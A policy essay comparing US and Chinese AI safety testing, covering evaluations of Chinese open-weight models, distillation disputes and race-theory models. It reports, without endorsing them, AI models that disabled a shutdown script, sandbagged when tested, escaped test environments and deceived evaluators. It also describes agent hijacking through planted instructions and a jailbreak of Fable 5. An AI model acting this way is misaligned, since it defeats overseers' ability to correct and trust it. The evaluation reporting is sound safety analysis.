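**The regulator's authority** is the main advantage of the Chinese system. Zhao says that officials can inspect training data and algorithms and set conditions on public access. UK AISI had no such authority over GPT-5.5. It could tell OpenAI about a jailbreak but couldn't make the company wait until somebody had checked the fix.

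That authority weakens when a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights. According to Zhao, publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public, and the developer has little control over copies once other people have them. By the same logic, a powerful model kept for internal use could also fall outside the pre-launch checks, because it provides no public service to assess. These gaps are serious for foreign governments, which have more reason to worry about what a Chinese model can do than about what it tells users in China.

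### What China's frontier safety guidance covers

Many of the risks missing from the standard appear in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the technical committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards, including GB/T 45654, wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government issued the framework on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan.

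Loss of control has become more prominent with each version. The first, from September 2024, did not rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle on preventing loss of control (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to the second version, and thought it might serve as a foundation for later policy.

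By the third version, the committee could point to incidents that had reportedly already happened. That version describes models that disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task, models that deliberately performed worse once they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores. The last case sounds very much like the July 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing site Hugging Face by agents that had escaped from OpenAI.

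TC260 warns that a model may deceive its evaluators or hide what it can do. Apollo had the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The committee also sees signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve themselves, and urges people to watch for the technology advancing beyond human control.

None of this is binding. Zhao points out that developers are asked to validate safety during training, but no independent evaluator gains an enforceable right to observe this. China's Foreign Ministry spokesman described the contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). A company could meet every numerical threshold in GB/T 45654 without finding out whether its model deceives evaluators.

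This may change first with AI agents. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies, including the cyberspace regulator, issued a policy that requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. China has not proposed Anthropic's idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

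The China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing research institutions, looks more like the allied institutes. One of these institutions, Shanghai AI Laboratory, does its own research on frontier risks. Neither the association nor the laboratory has the regulator's power over product launches.

Even Framework 3.0, the Chinese document closest to the allied institutes' concerns, treats American policy as part of the danger. TC260 lists export controls among the safety risks because a country could use them to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. It also criticises closed models, the kind that the leading American companies sell, as hard for outsiders to audit, though it accepts that users can strip the safeguards from open ones.

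### Did China try to join the allied testing network?

It is unclear whether Beijing ever asked to join, or whether the members ever invited it. Chinese officials have publicly favoured other forums. The Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI. TC260's Framework 3.0 proposes working through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it calls authoritative and open.

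Chinese state media do complain about exclusion. China Daily wrote in September 2026 that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", as quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But the newspaper was attacking calls by American AI executives to slow frontier development and did not mention the institutes' network, so its complaint isn't evidence that China had applied to join it.

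Some Chinese scholars would prefer to deal with Washington directly. Xiao, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) propose in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that the two countries support joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing. A Chinese application to the network seems unlikely on this evidence, since Beijing would have been asking to join a group that others had designed. An invitation would have been harder to dismiss, given how often China objects to being left out.

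| | United States and Britain, within the allied testing network | China |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests cover | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the conduct of models, including agents | Mainly prohibited content, refusals and training data; frontier risks appear in guidance |
| Who tests | Developers, with UK AISI, CAISI or private evaluators when a developer agrees | Companies assess their own services; regulators can inspect training data and algorithms |
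| When | Sometimes before release; at any time once a model is public | Before a public launch, for services that need an assessment; in-house again after important updates |
| Legal force | Companies give early access voluntarily and need not act on the findings | The Interim Measures bind companies; GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard; Framework 3.0 is guidance |
| What becomes public | Some evaluation reports and the results of joint exercises; testers keep some questions secret | The standard and the framework; companies must tell users a service's limitations, but the standard's transparency rules don't require test scores |

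## What can each side learn by testing the other's models alone?

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI all publish their models' weights, so American and British testers can study leading Chinese models without any agreement with Beijing. Chinese testers have a harder job because the strongest American models are closed, and their owners set the terms of access.

President Trump's AI Action Plan made this work official US policy in July 2025, directing CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI also has to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in those models. By August 2026 it had published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, one jointly with UK AISI.

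### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks.

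The gap varied widely by subject. In scores CAISI published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 nearly matched the best American model on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (89.0% against 90.2%). On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The closest comparison is probably with gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the group. V3.1 beat gpt-oss at fixing real software problems but lost to it on both cyber benchmarks.

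DeepSeek's security results were much worse. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. A company deciding whether to use the model would need to know the actual rates, because a ratio of 12 could mean 12 hijackings in 100 attempts against one, or 60 against five.

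CAISI also sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A response isn't always useful to an attacker, though. CAISI also scored how much relevant detail the answers contained in its later test of GLM-5.2.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mini, an American model, matched the best DeepSeek model's performance at a 35% lower price on average.

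CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. When CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. China's content standard, GB/T 45654, penalises answers that violate "socialist core values". A company that trains its model to meet that standard will therefore probably score worse on CAISI's tests, so this result reflects a political disagreement as much as a flaw in the model.

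### What later tests found

The 2025 security results don't hold for every Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, even though CAISI chose the most effective of 31 attacks for each kind of scenario. But when an automated system kept devising new attacks, it succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against closed American models.

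Its safeguards were patchier. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits and were worded without any sign of a bad purpose. Its refusals seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what the answer could be used to do. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

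Independent tests have been most useful as a check on developers' own claims. DeepSeek's published figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. V4 Pro tied with GPT-5.5 at 96% on PUMaC, a public set of competition maths problems, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private benchmark. Developers may be choosing tests their models do well on, or the answers to public tests may have reached the training data. Tests the developer has never seen help with both problems.

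UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technically minded novice to that of an expert with ten years' experience. It also ran the models on "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network from the Kimi K3 assessment. It estimated the lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

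| Model | What the tests covered | Tester | Estimated lag behind the American frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects combined | CAISI | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | UK AISI | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | UK AISI | Below a non-frontier model released 7 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | Several subjects combined | CAISI | About 6 months |
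| GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | CAISI | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | UK AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | UK AISI | Just under 7 months |

The headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was released. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer of these simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

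A lag measured in months doesn't account for differences in price. At advertised rates, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra attempts could make up for a good deal of unreliability, though they won't help with a step the model can't do at all.

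The testers agree fairly well on GLM-5.2. CAISI and UK AISI both found its skill on cyber tasks comparable to that of Opus 4.6, and the security company Irregular put it in a similar range in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.2 often made a good start on Irregular's longer attack scenarios but didn't finish any of them. CAISI and UK AISI work closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be. Even so, open release had the advantage of letting several teams examine the same weights without relying on Z.ai.

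Exact scores are less stable. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the ExploitBench hacking test in CAISI's report and 24% in the later assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, presumably because something in the setup changed.

### Is CAISI a fair judge?

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, introduced CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek as a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the word "adversary". NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". A Chinese official who read these statements would have good reason to expect CAISI's evaluations to favour American models.

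A technical objection also applies, most clearly to the GLM-5.2 report. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its commercial service. It kept the American models' public filters on for the safeguard tests. It switched them off for the capability tests, as in the Kimi K3 assessment. Both choices are defensible, but both improve the American results. CAISI acknowledged that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

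The best defence of this method is that it matches what an attacker can do. An attacker can download GLM-5.2, run it without Z.ai's filters, and remove much of its refusal training, but can't do the same to a closed American model. The comparison is therefore a reasonable measure of the danger from each release. It's a poor measure of how carefully Z.ai trained the model, and it gives little help to a business that plans to use Z.ai's hosted version.

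CAISI's later record also counts against the charge of simple bias. It says it chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It has also published findings that were awkward for Washington. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on price, on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed the 2025 finding on cost. Lutnick's language is a good reason to distrust the press release, but the measurements look considerably more trustworthy.

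CAISI can't easily prove this to Beijing. DeepSeek can rerun the public benchmarks on V4 Pro, but not private ones such as PortBench, where the model trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points. Keeping a test private makes it harder to cheat on, but also harder for the other side to verify.

### What Chinese testers can reach

A Chinese laboratory can download gpt-oss and study it much as CAISI studied DeepSeek. To study closed American models, it has to use an interface whose owner can refuse service, limit queries or change the model.

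Even a tester who gains access may end up measuring the wrong model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. A Chinese team testing Fable 5's hacking skills from an ordinary account would have received some answers from Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and could have badly underestimated what Mythos 5 can do.

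China can learn about restricted American models from Western reports instead. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, includes scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models build exploits, Mythos Preview reached 57.2%, almost three times GLM-5.2's score. Chinese readers could see this result but had to take it on trust.

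### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial scale" through distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that these firms had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

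CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* reports US agencies' claim that Chinese AI firms used a grey market of proxies to get around American companies' geographic restrictions. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these firms develop models. The White House had made a similar charge in an April memo, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes.

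Anthropic has given the most specific public numbers, saying that three Chinese laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later reported further attempts from seven China-based laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and outsiders can't easily check its account records.

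AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the agencies' claims as groundless and called distillation a "common practice" that American companies use too. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote the ministry as also arguing that the technique is neutral. The ministry denied wrongdoing more clearly than it denied the copying itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted.

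This dispute is a problem for safety testing because a serious test can look a lot like distillation to the developer. UK AISI's ten attempts at the simulated network allow up to 100 million tokens each, or a billion in all, and the agencies measured the alleged copying in billions. Testing safeguards also means trying to jailbreak the model, which the White House memo listed among the offences. An American company that saw this traffic coming from China would probably block it, and could not quickly tell a safety researcher from a competitor.

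### The suspension of June 2026

The US government has shown that it can also close the interface itself. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

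Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change and said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic on the model's "alignment" with American interests.

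As Anthropic described it, the order covered all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. It would therefore apply to British staff at UK AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A tester who relies on an American company's interface can lose access overnight, even in a friendly country.

The government had acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass mattered little because several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting its model back on sale, but its argument also shows a practical use for testing Chinese models, because the harm from a bypass on one side depends partly on what people can already get from the other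 side's models.

### What outside testers miss

Tests of open weights usually come too late to affect a release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after Z.ai published the model, and its report on Kimi K2 Thinking came out 36 days after that model's release. By then anyone could have downloaded the weights, and neither the developer nor a government could recall them. UK AISI therefore treats the time open models take to catch up with closed ones as preparation time for defenders, who can use the stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses first.

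Kimi K3 was a partial exception. UK AISI and CAISI published their results four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of cyber tests, and whatever they found, they had no authority to delay the release.

Elicitation, or bringing out a model's full abilities, is also harder without the developer's help. CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's maths tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower. That prompt only changed the format of the answers. A developer could know far more effective methods and keep them to itself. UK AISI says its results probably understate the open-weight models' abilities slightly, since it made no special effort to elicit them.

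The largest gap is information that companies keep private. CAISI can inspect every parameter of GLM-5.2 and still know nothing about accidents during its training or about the next model Z.ai is training. A Chinese tester with an ordinary account knows even less about unreleased American models. If a model became dangerous before release, for instance by breaking out of a test environment, neither government could count on discovering it through its own tests.

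## Does a state gain by making its rival's AI safer?

A state gains from making its rival's AI safer if the drop in accident risk matters more to it than the advantage the help gives its rival. Nobody can measure either quantity well for AI, which is why much of the disagreement is about how large they are. Formal models of technology races show conditions in which help is likely to backfire, but they don't settle the question.

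### Reasons to help

AI accidents can cross borders. In 2026, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Criminals could also steal a closed model and use it anywhere, and they can download an open-weight model without stealing it. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argues that a model can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it comes from San Francisco or Shenzhen.

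A state that fears its rival is careless can also become less careful itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it. A government with good evidence that its rival tests carefully has less reason to accept these risks.

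Cooperation also gives a state information about its rival. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, said that Washington can learn from talks where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that talks help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Her comments would give Chinese officials who read them a good reason to disclose less.

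### Reasons to hold back

Safety work often makes a product better. DeepSeek's agents, for example, were much easier to hijack than American ones in CAISI's tests. An American fix would protect DeepSeek's users but also remove a good reason for businesses to avoid DeepSeek. Testing methods can also improve a product, since a technique that brings out a model's full ability for a tester may do the same for its developer.

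Some kinds of technical work reveal much more than others, and a few could expose secrets or help an attacker. A rival might also promise better precautions only in return for advanced chips.

### A break-even rule

These arguments fit into one inequality. A state should share a safety measure if:

**fall in the rival's accident probability × harm to the state from an accident > rise in the rival's chance of leading × cost to the state of that lead**

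Suppose, for illustration, that an accident in the rival's country would do the state 100 units of harm, and the rival's lead would do it 60. Sharing a safety measure cuts the accident risk by 5 percentage points, which reduces the state's expected harm by 5 units. It also raises the rival's chance of leading by 5 points, which adds 3 units. The state should share the measure, because doing so reduces its expected harm by 2 units overall.

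But once the measure has lowered the danger, the rival may move faster, for instance by releasing models sooner. If this risk compensation halves the safety gain and raises the rival's chance of leading by 6 percentage points instead of 5, the state gains 2.5 units and loses 3.6, so it is better off keeping the measure to itself.

| Illustrative case | Fall in accident risk | Rise in rival's chance of leading | Gain | Loss | Share? |
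|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk compensation | 5 points | 5 points | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Risk compensation | 2.5 points | 6 points | 2.5 | 3.6 | No |
| A modest measure that gives little away | 2.5 points | 1 point | 2.5 | 0.6 | Yes |

At these stakes, sharing a safety measure is worthwhile only if it cuts the rival's accident risk by at least 0.6 percentage points for each point it adds to the rival's chance of leading. A modest measure that does little to improve the rival's products can therefore be better to share than a powerful one.

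The answer also depends on how much harm the rival's lead would do. If it would do 200 units of harm instead of 60, the first case becomes a loss of 10 against a gain of 5. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out accidents, on the reasoning that defeat is an immediate danger while misaligned AI is a future one. Under this formula, a state never gains by helping its rival if the help makes the rival any stronger, but this follows from leaving out accidents.

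The harm from an accident varies just as much. An engineered pathogen or an AI that escapes human control could hurt every country, while an AI that accidentally shuts down a hospital would mostly hurt the country where the hospital is. The case for helping a rival is strongest for accidents that could hurt every country, but there is the least evidence about how likely those are.

The rule covers only a single gift, not anything the rival gives in return or any change in how carefully the state itself behaves. Race models are meant to account for that behaviour.

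### Why racers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

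A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore equals the ratio of the two losses in the break-even rule, so the illustrative 60 and 100 give an enmity of 0.6.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that slightly reduces its safety is more likely to win but less likely to avoid disaster if it does. With *n* teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), where these effects balance, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity would each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity fell by half, both would choose complete safety.

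The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Full enmity, capability matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity never makes the race more dangerous, and complete ignorance is always safest. Learning about a rival's capability can help or hurt. At half enmity, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. In the last row, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead.

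The assumed trade-off between safety and capability fits AI reasonably well, since safety work competes with capability research for chips, staff and time. Other assumptions fit badly. There may be no single finish line, and an AI model doesn't have to be the world's best to cause an accident. It is also unrealistic to assume that rivals know nothing about each other's capabilities, since public tests put Chinese models about half a year behind the leading ones.

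The model also cannot represent a discovery that reduces how much safety precautions slow a developer down, which is what a shared safety measure would usually be. In the model, sharing can help only by reducing enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could build the trust needed to reduce it.

### When a safety breakthrough changes nothing

Robert Trager and four colleagues modelled the case in which safety becomes cheaper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model, which the group and Trager turned into an interactive tool.

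Each level of safety limits the performance a developer can reach. A safety breakthrough lets the developer build an equally capable system with less risk, or a more capable system with the same risk. Competition pushes developers toward the more capable system, so every company could learn the new method and still release systems as dangerous as before.

People also take more risk when they have seatbelts or bicycle helmets, but usually not enough to cancel the whole benefit. Modeling Cooperation thinks AI is more vulnerable to this effect because companies are competing, regulation may be absent, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

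The exception is a developer already taking so much risk that improving performance further would be too expensive. It has little to gain from taking more risk, so a safety improvement reduces the danger. For more cautious developers, a small improvement may encourage risk-taking, and only a very large one is sure to help.

In this model, a truly careless developer is the best one to help. This is awkward for Washington, because a common objection to helping China is that Chinese developers would be careless. The danger lies in helping a fairly careful rival that has been holding back and would move faster if it felt safer. This conclusion depends on the careless developer having reached a real limit. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that a safety improvement could help researchers push that limit back, and some risk compensation would then return.

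Safety work could raise the total risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey, mentions modelling in which safety investment speeds up the release of less mature systems. In Trager's model this requires two restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice. A more realistic worry is that faster release offsets part of the safety gain. In the first illustrative case above, the state can lose up to 40% of that gain and still break even, provided the rival's chance of leading doesn't rise any further.

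These conditions fit AI fairly well. The Chinese regulator's power over public products should limit risk compensation somewhat. But for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, developers in both countries are still largely free to respond to a safety gain by moving faster.

### What rivals should know about each other

Test results show how strong a model is as well as how safe it is, so sharing them could change the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study this with a more general version of the Armstrong model, in which two states compete and the stronger performer doesn't always win. A parameter they call decisiveness determines how much a small lead improves a state's odds. At zero, each state has an even chance whatever it does, and at very high values the better performer is certain to win.

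More decisive races, in which a performance lead does more to determine the winner, are usually more dangerous because cutting corners does more to help a state win. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart in capability tend to compete less, while states that learn they are close may drastically cut safety. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer until decisiveness reached about 6, and secrecy was safer above that. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 (when capability runs from 0 to 1.44) gives the stronger state about a 65% chance of winning.

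Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can backfire. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build more missiles. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it to illustrate their model.

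So far, a small lead in AI doesn't seem to decide the race. Chinese developers have stayed in it while trailing by several months, and customers use models that aren't the best available. Sharing some information about capabilities is therefore probably safer now than it would be if AI systems began to improve their successors quickly, because a lead of a few months could then be decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster, which fits AI much better than the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. Both states then invest less in safety, because each bears the burden of its own caution while part of the benefit goes to the other. They also find that a state takes more risk when its rival is less concerned about a disaster, as they expect autocracies to be. This formalizes the fear that a careless rival will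 make everyone less safe, and it gives a state a direct interest in how safe its rival's AI is.

Safety measures that also help a weaker rival catch up carry a separate danger, because they could lead it to use a risky technology it would otherwise avoid. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one isn't very capable, the weaker state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

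### Can better safety make restraint easier?

In the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, each side chooses its safety level once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two developers can keep adjusting their speed while a safety threshold rises steadily. Development is safe below the threshold, and above it both developers face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. The developers are firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

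In this model, faster safety progress favours restraint, which seems like the opposite of risk compensation. This happens because a developer that keeps pace with the threshold gives up less when the threshold rises quickly, and it can respond if its rival breaks away. Faster progress doesn't guarantee restraint, because a race can remain a stable outcome even when safety advances almost as fast as capability possibly can. Restraint is also harder when developers can hide their internal models' capabilities.

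A greater risk of disaster also favours restraint, so the kind of help probably matters. A measure that raises the level at which AI is safe should encourage both sides to wait, but one that only makes exceeding that level less deadly might encourage them to race.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates what shared safety commitments could add to a pause agreed between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both countries stop capability research and monitor each other, but their computing power keeps growing, so a secret restart becomes more dangerous every month. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the monitoring it requires after 18.9 months. If the follower also commits to match the leader's safety research, and the leader can verify this, the risk of catastrophe under the agreement falls by about a third, both countries have more to lose by cheating, and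 the agreement can last 25.5 months.

All these figures come from an invented scenario and assume that safety research doesn't speed up capability, which is the point in dispute. The follower in the scenario initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and halving the rate of spread would give the leader almost three extra months before the follower caught up. Safety work that also spread many capability ideas would let the follower catch up sooner, and could shorten the agreement it was supposed to prolong.

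Safety work may still be worthwhile when nobody slows down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes a companion model of three competing firms. When each firm must devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. Under a common limit on capability research, the risk is about 4%. The requirement fixes the share of computing power each firm devotes to safety, so it rules out one way a firm might respond by taking more risk.

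### The dispute over chips for safety

Under one proposed bargain, the United States would relax its export controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, says Washington should reject this in 2026, as it did in 2024. He recalls that in the 2024 talks the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

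The break-even rule mostly supports Singer. Advanced chips would probably raise China's chance of leading far more than a safety method would. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months with equal computing power. The United States would also give up something concrete for promises it could not easily check from outside.

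A trade of this general kind could be rational in principle. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the weaker state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries with it. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because both states prefer it to a race, but when the rewards of leading are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between them. Trading chips for safety would be a weaker bargain for Washington, because China would promise precautions rather than give up a technology.

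Washington's own chip policy complicates the argument. In May 2026, AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that the United States had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said he did not know about the approvals. If the report is right, Washington was willing to allow some advanced chip sales anyway, and a supporter of the bargain could reasonably ask why it shouldn't get safety commitments in return.

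### How the two sides see cooperation

Bessent also said he didn't think the two countries would hold AI talks if China were ahead. He argued that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was in the lead, and that the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into the rules before taking them to the world. On this view, safety cooperation is a way to use a lead, so anything that narrows the lead weakens the case for talks.

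Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is more doubtful that the rivalry allows much cooperation. He told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. VOA reports that he thought the modest results of the September 2026 summit might be near the limit of cooperation, though he still saw value in dialogue that helps both governments understand the risks.

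Advocates of narrow cooperation want to limit it to subjects that do little to help a rival compete. Singer supports talks on how to test for extreme risks, but would withhold dangerous biological knowledge and the methods testers use to make models disclose sensitive data. He thinks the chances of cooperation have improved since 2024 because China now invests more in safety. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, for example, said that Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks gave results similar to his company's. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, would start smaller, with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

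Chinese officials have objected to limits on capability, especially export controls, much more than to safety testing. To them, an American proposal to slow AI development can easily look like a way to keep China behind. But some scholars at Tsinghua University favour joint discussions on evaluation, so this suspicion doesn't extend to every kind of cooperation.

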